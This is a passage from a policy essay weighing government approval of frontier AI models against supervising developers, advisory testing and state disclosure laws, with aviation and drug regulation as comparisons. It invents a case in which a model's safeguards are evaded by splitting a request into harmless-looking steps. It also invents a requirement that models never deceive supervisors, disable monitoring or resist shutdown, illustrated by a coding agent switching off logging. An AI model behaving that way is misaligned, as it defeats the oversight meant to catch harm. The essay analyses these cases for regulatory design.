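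Salvador proposes identifiers for models, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware that can verify which model came out of an approved training run. He expects developers to behave well because they will soon need approval for their next model. These measures would discourage cheating, but secret internal use would remain hard to detect. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that appeared in the company's published charts but were not on the market. Under Salvador's scheme, a company would need certification to deploy models like these internally, and the regulator would have to find out what was running on the company's computers.

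He considers the certification basis perhaps the most threatening problem. Regulators may fail to foresee a harm, assume that nothing worse than past accidents can happen, or miss how several features that look safe could fail together. His proposed remedies include public comment, studies of new risks and, at first, broad principles alongside precise rules. These would help the regulator find missing requirements, but it still could not tell when it had found them all.

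Even a good list is of little use without reliable tests. Salvador calls for more research, but two years later such tests are still lacking. In its June 2026 comments on a different policy framework, the Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors that did not yet exist. Heron's refusal test was comparatively easy to write because evaluators could count the answers, but they can't find out whether a model would resist human control by counting refusals.

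Another challenge is delay, which Salvador fears could end the United States' lead in AI. To save time, he proposes planning the tests during training and checking results as they arrive, and he expects both sides to get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but that improvement took four decades, longer than a frontier developer would wait.

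The last of the five is the compute threshold. Salvador cites research showing that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Hardware also gets cheaper. Training a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold cost over $150 million in 2024 and, according to one projection, will cost $1 million by 2028.

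A regulator would therefore want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models and raise it to keep its workload manageable. Salvador suggests several tiers, with lighter duties for less risky models, and a power to adjust the threshold. These measures would ease the conflict, but the regulator would still need another way to recognise dangerous models that took little computation to train.

### What has changed since 2024

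The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that California and New York use the same threshold in state law, while the EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP. When Salvador wrote, no known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but he expected the largest future models to.

Many leading models have instead stayed below the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure covers later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is comparable to the total in Salvador's compute report. A reply to that post notes that the Mythos and Fable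 models may still have exceeded the threshold. Under Salvador's scheme, the other models would have needed certification only if the regulator had used its power to call them in, which it might not have known to do.

McCandlish repeats Anthropic's call for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover more models than Salvador planned for. Salvador expected developers to start no more than a few projects a year, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models worldwide will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Its growth rates imply about 40 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 alone. A national regulator would not have to review them all, and Anthropic's proposed financial thresholds would exclude some. But the research group Epoch AI concludes that any rule with a compute threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold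 over time.

Salvador also assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one to two years, but Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026. A regulator might still be negotiating requirements for one model when the developer applied to train the next.

Finally, capabilities have become harder to forecast from pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that the gains now come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that its capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasise this kind of training.

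Checkpoint tests would still be useful, because they measure a model's abilities regardless of what caused the improvement. But developers would need forecasts for reinforcement learning too, and until they can make accurate ones, the board would have to accept wide ranges. If the forecast for the halfway point had been 30 to 60 percent, Heron's score of 52 percent would not have triggered a review.

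## The case against an approval requirement

Some opponents of an approval requirement think it does not suit AI, at least for now, because AI lacks the features that let governments approve medicines and airliners. Others think even a workable requirement would do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and drawing effort away from better defences. Better tests would address much of the first objection but very little of the second.

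### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the most careful argument that approval does not fit AI. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, so the paper draws on medicines rather than aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell think an approval regulator's two powers, requiring tests and vetoing products, strengthen each other. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than they are. They also have a reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the regulator has yet to approve.

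Drug approval works, according to Carpenter and Ezell, because medicine meets several conditions. The regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and when someone is testing it. Researchers know most of the things that can go wrong and how to measure them. A company would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely in secret, partly because insurers would not pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell find that nearly all of these conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI.

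The first problem is defining the product. Thousands of patients who take a drug have all taken the same molecule, so a regulator can pool their experiences. Customers can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, so an incident with one version may reveal little about another. There is also no agreed measure of which models are risky enough to need approval. Supporters can answer that a regulator can identify a set of weights exactly. That defines the product when an unaltered model runs on the developer's own computers, but not when other people have changed the model.

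An unreleased model can also be dangerous in a way that an unreleased drug usually isn't, because few people want to take a failed drug, but a thief could use a stolen model at once. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would also have to cover large training runs or data centres, as it does in *Certified Safe*.

Carpenter and Ezell's deeper objection concerns uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Drug reviewers rarely face this problem with liver damage, for example, because they have decades of data on how to detect it and what it leads to. AI regulators have no comparable data on catastrophes, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that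 regulators use on financial firms. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis too, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

One reply is that not knowing the risk is a reason for more caution. Carpenter and Ezell partly agree. They accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start, but add that an imagined disaster does not by itself justify the strictest rule available. Uncertainty seems to me a good reason to test models before release, but a poor reason to trust the certificate afterwards. Passing shows only that the testers did not find the dangers they thought to look for. It would be much stronger evidence of safety for cyberattacks than for loss of control, where testers know less about what to look for.

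A drug's side effects mostly affect the people who take it, but a model released in one country can harm people elsewhere who have never used it. Common international rules would therefore matter more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation gives supporters some encouragement, because European regulators used to demand weaker evidence than the FDA but moved towards the American standard. Critics of regulation often expect countries to compete by lowering their standards instead.

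Finally, many organisations may contribute to one AI system. The company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that trained it, and its choices about safeguards affect the risk even if it lacks the expertise to test the result. If training gets cheaper, small organisations that are hard to monitor could build powerful models. Close supervision also takes a lot of people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete the follow-up studies they promised. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the manufacturers had completed only 26 of 85.

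Supporters reply that frontier training needs large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell accept that regulators could detect large training runs this way, and that high costs might leave only a few firms to supervise. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP still takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so developers training at that scale remain fairly easy to find.

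Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible. They judge the worst obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Approval would become more plausible if development stayed with a few visible firms and if evaluators settled on standard tests whose results regulators could compare across models. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it easier to experiment with them.

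Carpenter and Ezell expect any approval system for AI to grow out of lighter rules. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Regulators could learn in a similar way from reports that AI developers are required to file. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe harm could occur before regulators have learned enough to prevent it. Crises helped bring about the drug reforms, while approving AI models in advance is meant to prevent harm without waiting for a crisis.

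### A fixed purpose and known physics

Aircraft are in some ways a worse comparison for AI than medicines are. An airliner exists to carry people or cargo, and engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate much of its behaviour before anyone flies it. A language model has no single purpose, and developers have no comparable theory for predicting its behaviour.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues explain in a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), that tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as a crash test imitates common road accidents. But developers cannot know every use of a general-purpose model when they create it, so it is unclear what a test should imitate. Approval is possible for AI with a fixed purpose. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, each for a particular medical purpose.

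The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether an ability is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and a marketing department might request both. A regulator that required models to be unusable for phishing would have to forbid a great deal of ordinary writing.

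The analogy to aviation may still work if certification covers less. *Certified Safe* would approve a model for a stated use, and Anthropic's framework covers only four categories of catastrophic risk, so neither requires a regulator to decide what counts as a safe email. Aviation rules also address deliberate misuse to a small extent. After hijackers used airliners as weapons in September 2001, the FAA added reinforced cockpit doors to its design standards, though airport screening and other measures remained the main protection against hijacking.

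How well a certificate can limit misuse depends on the ability in question. Detailed help with making a pathogen is dangerous enough that a regulator could reasonably want a model to refuse it to almost everyone. Help with finding security holes is harder to restrict, because defenders need the same help as attackers. A certificate could limit a model with this ability to vetted customers at first, but it couldn't make the ability harmless.

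The lack of a theory of AI models comparable to the physics of flight is less damaging than it first appears, since the FDA approves drugs on the strength of trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. Those trials are informative because later patients resemble the ones in the trial. Tests of an AI model are a weaker guide to its later use, because some users search for wording that defeats its safeguards and then tell others. Airplane tests don't have this problem, because users can't remove a plane's ability to climb on one engine by discovering new wording. The fictional model Heron did worse on the regulator's private requests than on the ones its developer had prepared for, and real attackers would keep trying new requests.

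The differences between aircraft and AI models therefore seem to rule out any certificate declaring a general-purpose model safe for everything. A narrower certificate covering a few dangerous abilities could still work, provided that testing continued after release.

### Whether licensing would make society less safe

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to licensing even if the tests were good. They first set out their reasons in a June 2023 article in their newsletter, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers could ignore the law, and that monitoring data centres would require ever more intrusive surveillance as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models when they wrote, could be trained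 for under $1 million. As costs fall, licensing might delay malicious developers by a few years.

An approval requirement would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. If thousands of applications relied on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software might find that every other employer used the same model. The few companies would also have great influence over what people could discuss with a chatbot.

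These two complaints are in tension, because if anybody can build an unlicensed model, the licensed companies do not have much of a monopoly. Both can be true only if the law restrains honest developers but fails to stop the others. That is possible, but the damage to competition would then depend on how many honest developers the law covers. Both complaints were also about a system in which only licensed companies could build the best models. A type certificate approves a product, and any company may apply for one, so certification would concentrate the market only if small companies could not afford the process.

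The falling cost of training is a better argument, though it applies more to fixed thresholds than to a requirement that covers only frontier models. Training a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, while the most capable new models remain very expensive. A frontier-only requirement would therefore delay the spread of each dangerous ability without preventing it, and whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how useful that delay is.

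*AI as Normal Technology* proposes relying mainly on resilience instead, meaning society's capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers would use AI. Email providers can filter phishing messages whatever model wrote them, and suppliers can restrict dangerous biological materials. Such defences also work against stolen and foreign models, whereas a system that depends on keeping dangerous models off the market may fail completely when one set of weights leaks. Governments could help with early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

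Guha and colleagues also doubt that models are the right thing to regulate. In a widely reported 2023 exercise, students used chatbots to learn about making a pandemic virus. Guha and colleagues judged the chatbots' pointers substantially similar to what a reader can find on Wikipedia. That was a fair challenge to the evidence at the time, but models have become far more capable since, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much help an attacker could get from one now.

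Narayanan and Kapoor accept some regulation. They credit the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones with giving a young industry enough certainty to grow, although those rules mainly governed how drones were flown and didn't require approval of each design. They also concede that encouraging competition and open models, as they propose, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, so they want governments to be ready to change their policies.

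Supporters of an approval requirement can reply that a country can have both resilience and required approval, and that the requirement gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed a version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a response to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because its abilities emerge unpredictably, even for its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that for years software has found security holes faster than people can, that anyone could download it, and that it became a standard tool for defenders.

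They nonetheless expect a difficult transition, with risks for schools, hospitals and power grids, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders more time. But openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so in their view a stricter regime would have to restrict open models too and would keep getting stricter. They challenge supporters to say where the restrictions would stop.

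Much of this disagreement is about how many months a restriction gives defenders and how much a hospital can repair in that time, both of which could be measured. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that earlier tools had missed, which suggests that a few months' head start can be valuable, though only if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far to build resilience. That weakens both their alternative and the case for an approval requirement whose main benefit is time.

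Measurement could not settle other parts of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe to be such beliefs, since there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. Supporters of a requirement could answer that the people exposed to a dangerous release have not agreed to the risk either. Opponents also fear that officials would abuse a power over releases. American courts might limit that power on free-speech grounds, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation.

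### Who would gain from licensing

Another objection is that an approval requirement would benefit the largest AI companies. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor saw the campaign for AI licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford compliance staff that a new competitor cannot, and a licensing system would add to their influence by letting them dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

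Guha and colleagues think licensing is particularly open to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health occupations. They also doubt that an agency could recruit enough experts to judge applications or stop developers abroad from evading the rules. But they also cite studies finding that licensing improved the quality of care in health occupations that had previously been unregulated. A rule can help the companies it regulates and still protect the public, so showing that incumbents would gain does not settle whether the rule is worth having.

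The suspicion of regulatory capture was easy to understand in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. Microsoft called for licensing large models and the data centres that host them in a blueprint published around the same time. Two years later, both companies had changed their position.

At a U.S. Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (*Senate Hearing 119-143*). He argued that if rules kept American companies from getting data, building infrastructure or offering the products people wanted, customers would turn to better products from elsewhere. He was also nervous about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out what they should be. Microsoft's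 president, Brad Smith, agreed and warned that preapproval requirements would slow innovation.

Cruz phrased his question in a way that encouraged that answer, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He then said that people who board an airplane don't think about testing its safety themselves. They don't need to, partly because a regulator has approved the design.

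In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood. The reversal complicates the capture argument, because if licensing mainly protected the leading companies, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for it. OpenAI may expect to lose more from delays than it would gain from having fewer rivals. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block releases, may have made the opposite calculation. Neither company's motives are a good guide to the merits of licensing.

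Altman has since taken a position between his earlier two. In June 2026 he urged Congress to reject mandatory approval and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing models, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the evaluator cannot block a model's deployment under the federal framework OpenAI published that month. In September he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman and Amodei therefore both want the government to examine the most capable models before release, but they disagree about whether it should be able to block a model that does badly.

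## Supervising the developer, or reviewing models without a veto

A government has several options between a veto over every release and no rule at all. It can supervise the companies that build frontier models, test each model without the power to block its release, or make developers publish how they manage the risks. These arrangements are weaker than a type certificate in some respects, but they cover dangers that a check on the finished product would miss.

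A fictional developer called Alder shows the differences. Alder keeps its weights secure, has honest managers and follows its published safety policy. It tests a new model for help with biological weapons, finds nothing alarming and releases it. But its testers never tried splitting a request into harmless-looking steps, and a user who does so can get detailed help with making a pathogen. A regulator that had to approve the model might have found the weakness before release if its own testers had tried splitting requests.

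### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

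Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Once a company has shipped a pill, hardly anything it does can make that pill more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think widely used AI is more like banking, since attackers keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep watching for them. Aviation is somewhat like banking too, since a manufacturer's duties continue after certification.

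Some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own model. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, even if each passes its own review. For example, one might be a highly capable agent that knows little about pathogens, and the other a weaker model that knows more about them.

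Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. In one version, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Another advantage of a spending threshold is that, unlike one based on dangerous abilities, it would not give developers a reason to avoid looking for those abilities.

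These rules determine which companies the law covers but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties but endorse only some form of transparency. A developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or accept constant inspections and site licences, as a nuclear plant does. A legislature could also use the spending threshold to decide which companies must submit their models for approval, so the proposal is less of an alternative to certification than it appears.

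Disclosure alone would not stop Alder, but under stricter supervision an inspector might notice that nobody had tried splitting requests. The inspector would have to study the tests of that particular model, which is much of what a certification official would do.

A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are few frontier developers to watch. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to many smaller developers, though they would still want special rules for the frontier and heavy investment in society's defences.

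### Government examiners inside the company

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is much more specific about duties. It would cover a developer that has started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This brings back the compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. As in Anthropic's framework, the regulator would review the threshold regularly, and ARI wants an eventual move to a definition based on capabilities.

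Each covered developer would publish a safety framework for five risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it would have to explain how it tests for it and what result would make it act. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could raise them over time, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

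Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might later help check compliance, but would never judge the framework itself. One group of officials would test the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks, would examine how the company works. ARI wants both because officials testing a model may find that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while those examining the company may find that the developer never tested for that threshold.

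Alder would pass the check on whether it follows its framework. It might fail the other check if examiners had seen someone split requests at another company and now expected every developer to test for that. But ARI does not require the examiners' agreement before each release, so they might reach Alder too late.

One provision comes close to a gate. A developer's framework would have to state when the developer will stop developing or deploying a model, and ARI suggests pausing during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Doubt would then count against release, as it does in aircraft certification, but nobody has raised a doubt in Alder's case.

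If someone discovered the weakness after release, senior officials could order Alder to withdraw the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Withdrawal could work only if Alder had not published the weights.

The examiners would also see things that a regulator of public releases would not, because ARI's standards would apply to models that a company uses only internally. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research, including what share of the AI's work a person checks, and would report any major change within four business days. The government could learn of a dangerous project from these filings months before there was a product to certify.

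### How European aviation approves companies

European aviation regulators approve companies as well as products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally requires a company that applies for a type certificate to hold a design organisation approval. To get this approval, the company must have a system for managing safety, with a single manager accountable for it. It must also have people who independently verify the evidence that its designs comply, and others who monitor whether the whole system works.

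In return, the company may gain privileges. According to EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*, the agency can accept the company's compliance documents without further verification, and the company can do some work independently. For instance, it may classify a design change as minor and approve it, as long as it keeps records that officials can sample. EASA ties these privileges to particular technical areas, so a company that may approve its own cabin changes cannot necessarily do the same for flight controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the arrangement to certain major changes, based on experience with the existing privileges and to reduce paperwork.

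European regulators speed up parts of the process for companies they trust, but a new airliner design still needs its own certificate. An AI regulator could similarly let Alder approve small updates based on its record. That would make frequent updates much easier to handle, but Alder would still have to submit the new model for review.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA explored whether trust in a company could replace more of the product review. Its pilot programme, which ran from 2017 to 2022, covered software that is itself a medical device. Companies update such software often, while the legal framework for devices dates from 1976. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how the agency would appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", give a good company's products a shorter review, and then monitor how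 they performed in use.

Only nine companies took part. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs permission from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions. FDA staff talked to each company's engineers, security experts and clinical staff. From the companies and other sources, they collected about 250 performance measures, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to undo an update. To test the approach, the FDA planned to compare ordinary applications with mock ones that combined a company appraisal with a short product review. The mock applications did not affect which products reached the market.

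The appraisals were useful. The FDA learned more from evidence that a company's processes worked over time than from reading its written procedures. But it found that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk devices. It could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough.

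Alder's model is new and high-risk, so these findings count against replacing tests of the model with a good record. But the evidence is thin. All nine companies volunteered, few devices were available for the trial, and the first appraisals had no fixed criteria, which left the results too vague to support decisions.

Much of the difficulty was legal. The FDA could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. It also had to use a procedure for new types of device, in which each decision sets rules for all equivalent products, including those from companies nobody had appraised. The agency concluded that it needed new powers from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated.

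Congress could avoid the legal problem for AI by writing the necessary powers into a statute, but it would still have to decide how much of the product review to keep. For the future, the FDA suggested appraising a company once on whatever its products have in common and reviewing each device only for what the appraisal cannot reveal. For Alder, the product review would still have to include the tests for biological risk.

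### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. The requirement would start once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

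Alder might do almost as well under this system as under one with a veto. Government evaluators with classified knowledge of biological weapons might discover the weakness, and a careful company would presumably fix it before release. A veto matters more when the developer disputes the finding or thinks it can't wait. Advice without a veto therefore protects well against honest mistakes but much less against reckless companies.

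The Institute for Security and Technology thinks "mandatory" nearly means "advisory" here, and compares the result to a well-funded government team of testers with a disclosure rule. It considers that workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, which are irreversible. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Without a veto, that prevention would depend on the developer's cooperation.

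The deadline is a separate problem because it weakens the requirement most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI had too many models to test in time, Alder's model could go on sale untested, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would have to wait for the FAA. The institute suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. It also sees a benefit in OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

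Another advantage of an evaluator without a veto is that it can report what it finds before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. Its published evaluation could also include details missing from a certificate that a model met the requirements, such as that the model barely met them or that the testers found something worrying that no requirement covered. OpenAI would add periodic outside assessments of security and of powerful models in internal use, which a check at release would miss.

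### What the states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares them with other proposals and with European rules. All three laws require frontier developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. None requires them to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The table lists the three laws alongside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

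| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Law, 2025 | Law, 2025 | Law, 2026 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

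CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. SB 1047 would also have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluations for the later laws, then dropped them after the industry opposed them.

This is good evidence about what legislatures will pass, but not about what would work, because the companies subject to the laws helped shape them. The pattern can also change. Illinois adopted the audit requirement after the other two states had abandoned it, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's expectation that stricter rules will grow out of lighter ones.

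Alder could obey all three laws and still release its dangerous model. It would publish its framework and accurately report that its tests had found nothing alarming. In Illinois, an auditor would confirm that Alder had followed its own rules. The authorities might first learn of the weakness from an incident report, which all three states require within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

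ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Disclosure at least helps outsiders notice such changes, which could escape a regulator that looked only at finished models. Protected whistleblowers can also expose a manager who hides a bad test result, whereas a certification official might see only the results the company chose to submit.

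The laws may cover very few companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2026 CSIS found only three models above that compute level in Epoch AI's public estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The estimates may have missed others. If Alder had trained all its models with slightly less compute, it would not have had to publish a framework.

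OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, it would override working laws such as SB 53 with nothing yet able to replace them. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule was at least as protective, and would let states demand more.

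## Whether requirements can be written for a general-purpose model

A regulator that can refuse a model needs an agreed pass mark, so that developers know what a model must do to be approved. An airliner's certification basis draws on thousands of detailed conditions, most of which follow from its job of taking off, flying and landing with people inside. A general-purpose model has no single job from which a regulator could derive such a list.

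A regulator could still list a few things that a model must never do, whatever its use. This works only if someone can write those requirements well enough to base an approval on them.

### Two candidate requirements

*Certified Safe* offers three tests for requirements. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that evaluators have, or soon will have, a method that reliably passes compliant models and fails noncompliant ones. It should also be specific, with a number wherever possible. The list of requirements should be comprehensive, so that a model meeting every item is fit for release without further argument. Salvador quotes an aviation rule that is both demonstrable and specific: the power supply for an airliner's emergency lights must provide the required illumination for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

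Here are two requirements that an AI regulator might write, both invented for illustration:

- Biology: with its safeguards on, the model must not more than double the share of novices who can complete the laboratory work for making a virus, compared with novices who have only the internet.
- Control: the model must not deceive its supervisors, disable their monitoring or resist a shutdown.

The biology requirement is fairly specific. It gives a population, a comparison and a number, and the regulator could add which laboratory tasks count and how long people get to do them. Compliance also looks demonstrable, because researchers can recruit novices and run a trial. The requirement is far from comprehensive, since a trained virologist might need help with only one difficult step, and a model might help to design a pathogen that doesn't yet exist. But biologists know roughly what stages such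 a project involves, so the regulator would have some idea of what to add.

The control requirement is hard to apply because its terms are vague. For example, it is unclear whether a coding agent has disabled its supervisors' monitoring if it switches off a slow logging program to finish a job on time. The regulator could write a narrower requirement that the model never switch off a monitor in 10,000 staged tasks where doing so would help it finish. Evaluators could count violations, but a model could pass and still mislead its supervisors in some way that the tasks did not involve.

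A more specific control requirement therefore covers less of the danger. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety. He would include broad principles at first, but these don't solve the problem, because it is harder to show that a model meets them. Emergency lights don't pose the same problem, because engineers know what the lights are for and what could stop them working.

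Even aviation's standing rules have gaps. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, covering such things as the stairs between its decks. But the standing rules already covered most of what an airliner does, whereas an AI regulator would be writing mostly special conditions.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Even a well-worded requirement must specify a tolerable failure rate, and aviation sets that rate by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of airliners, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operating life of every airplane of that type. That means a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limit is about one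 in ten million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one must occur less than once in a billion hours to meet that objective.

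To estimate how often a catastrophe would occur, a manufacturer breaks it down into smaller failures and multiplies their probabilities, rather than flying a billion hours to check. In an example from the FAA guidance, two failures together would be catastrophic, and one of them can go unnoticed. If the hidden failure is present no more than one-thousandth of the time, and the other happens no more than once in a million flight hours, the combination should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Multiplying is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the manufacturer also has to look for a common cause that could produce both. The FAA treats the resulting number as a guideline, so meeting it is some of the evidence needed for approval, but not necessarily all of it.

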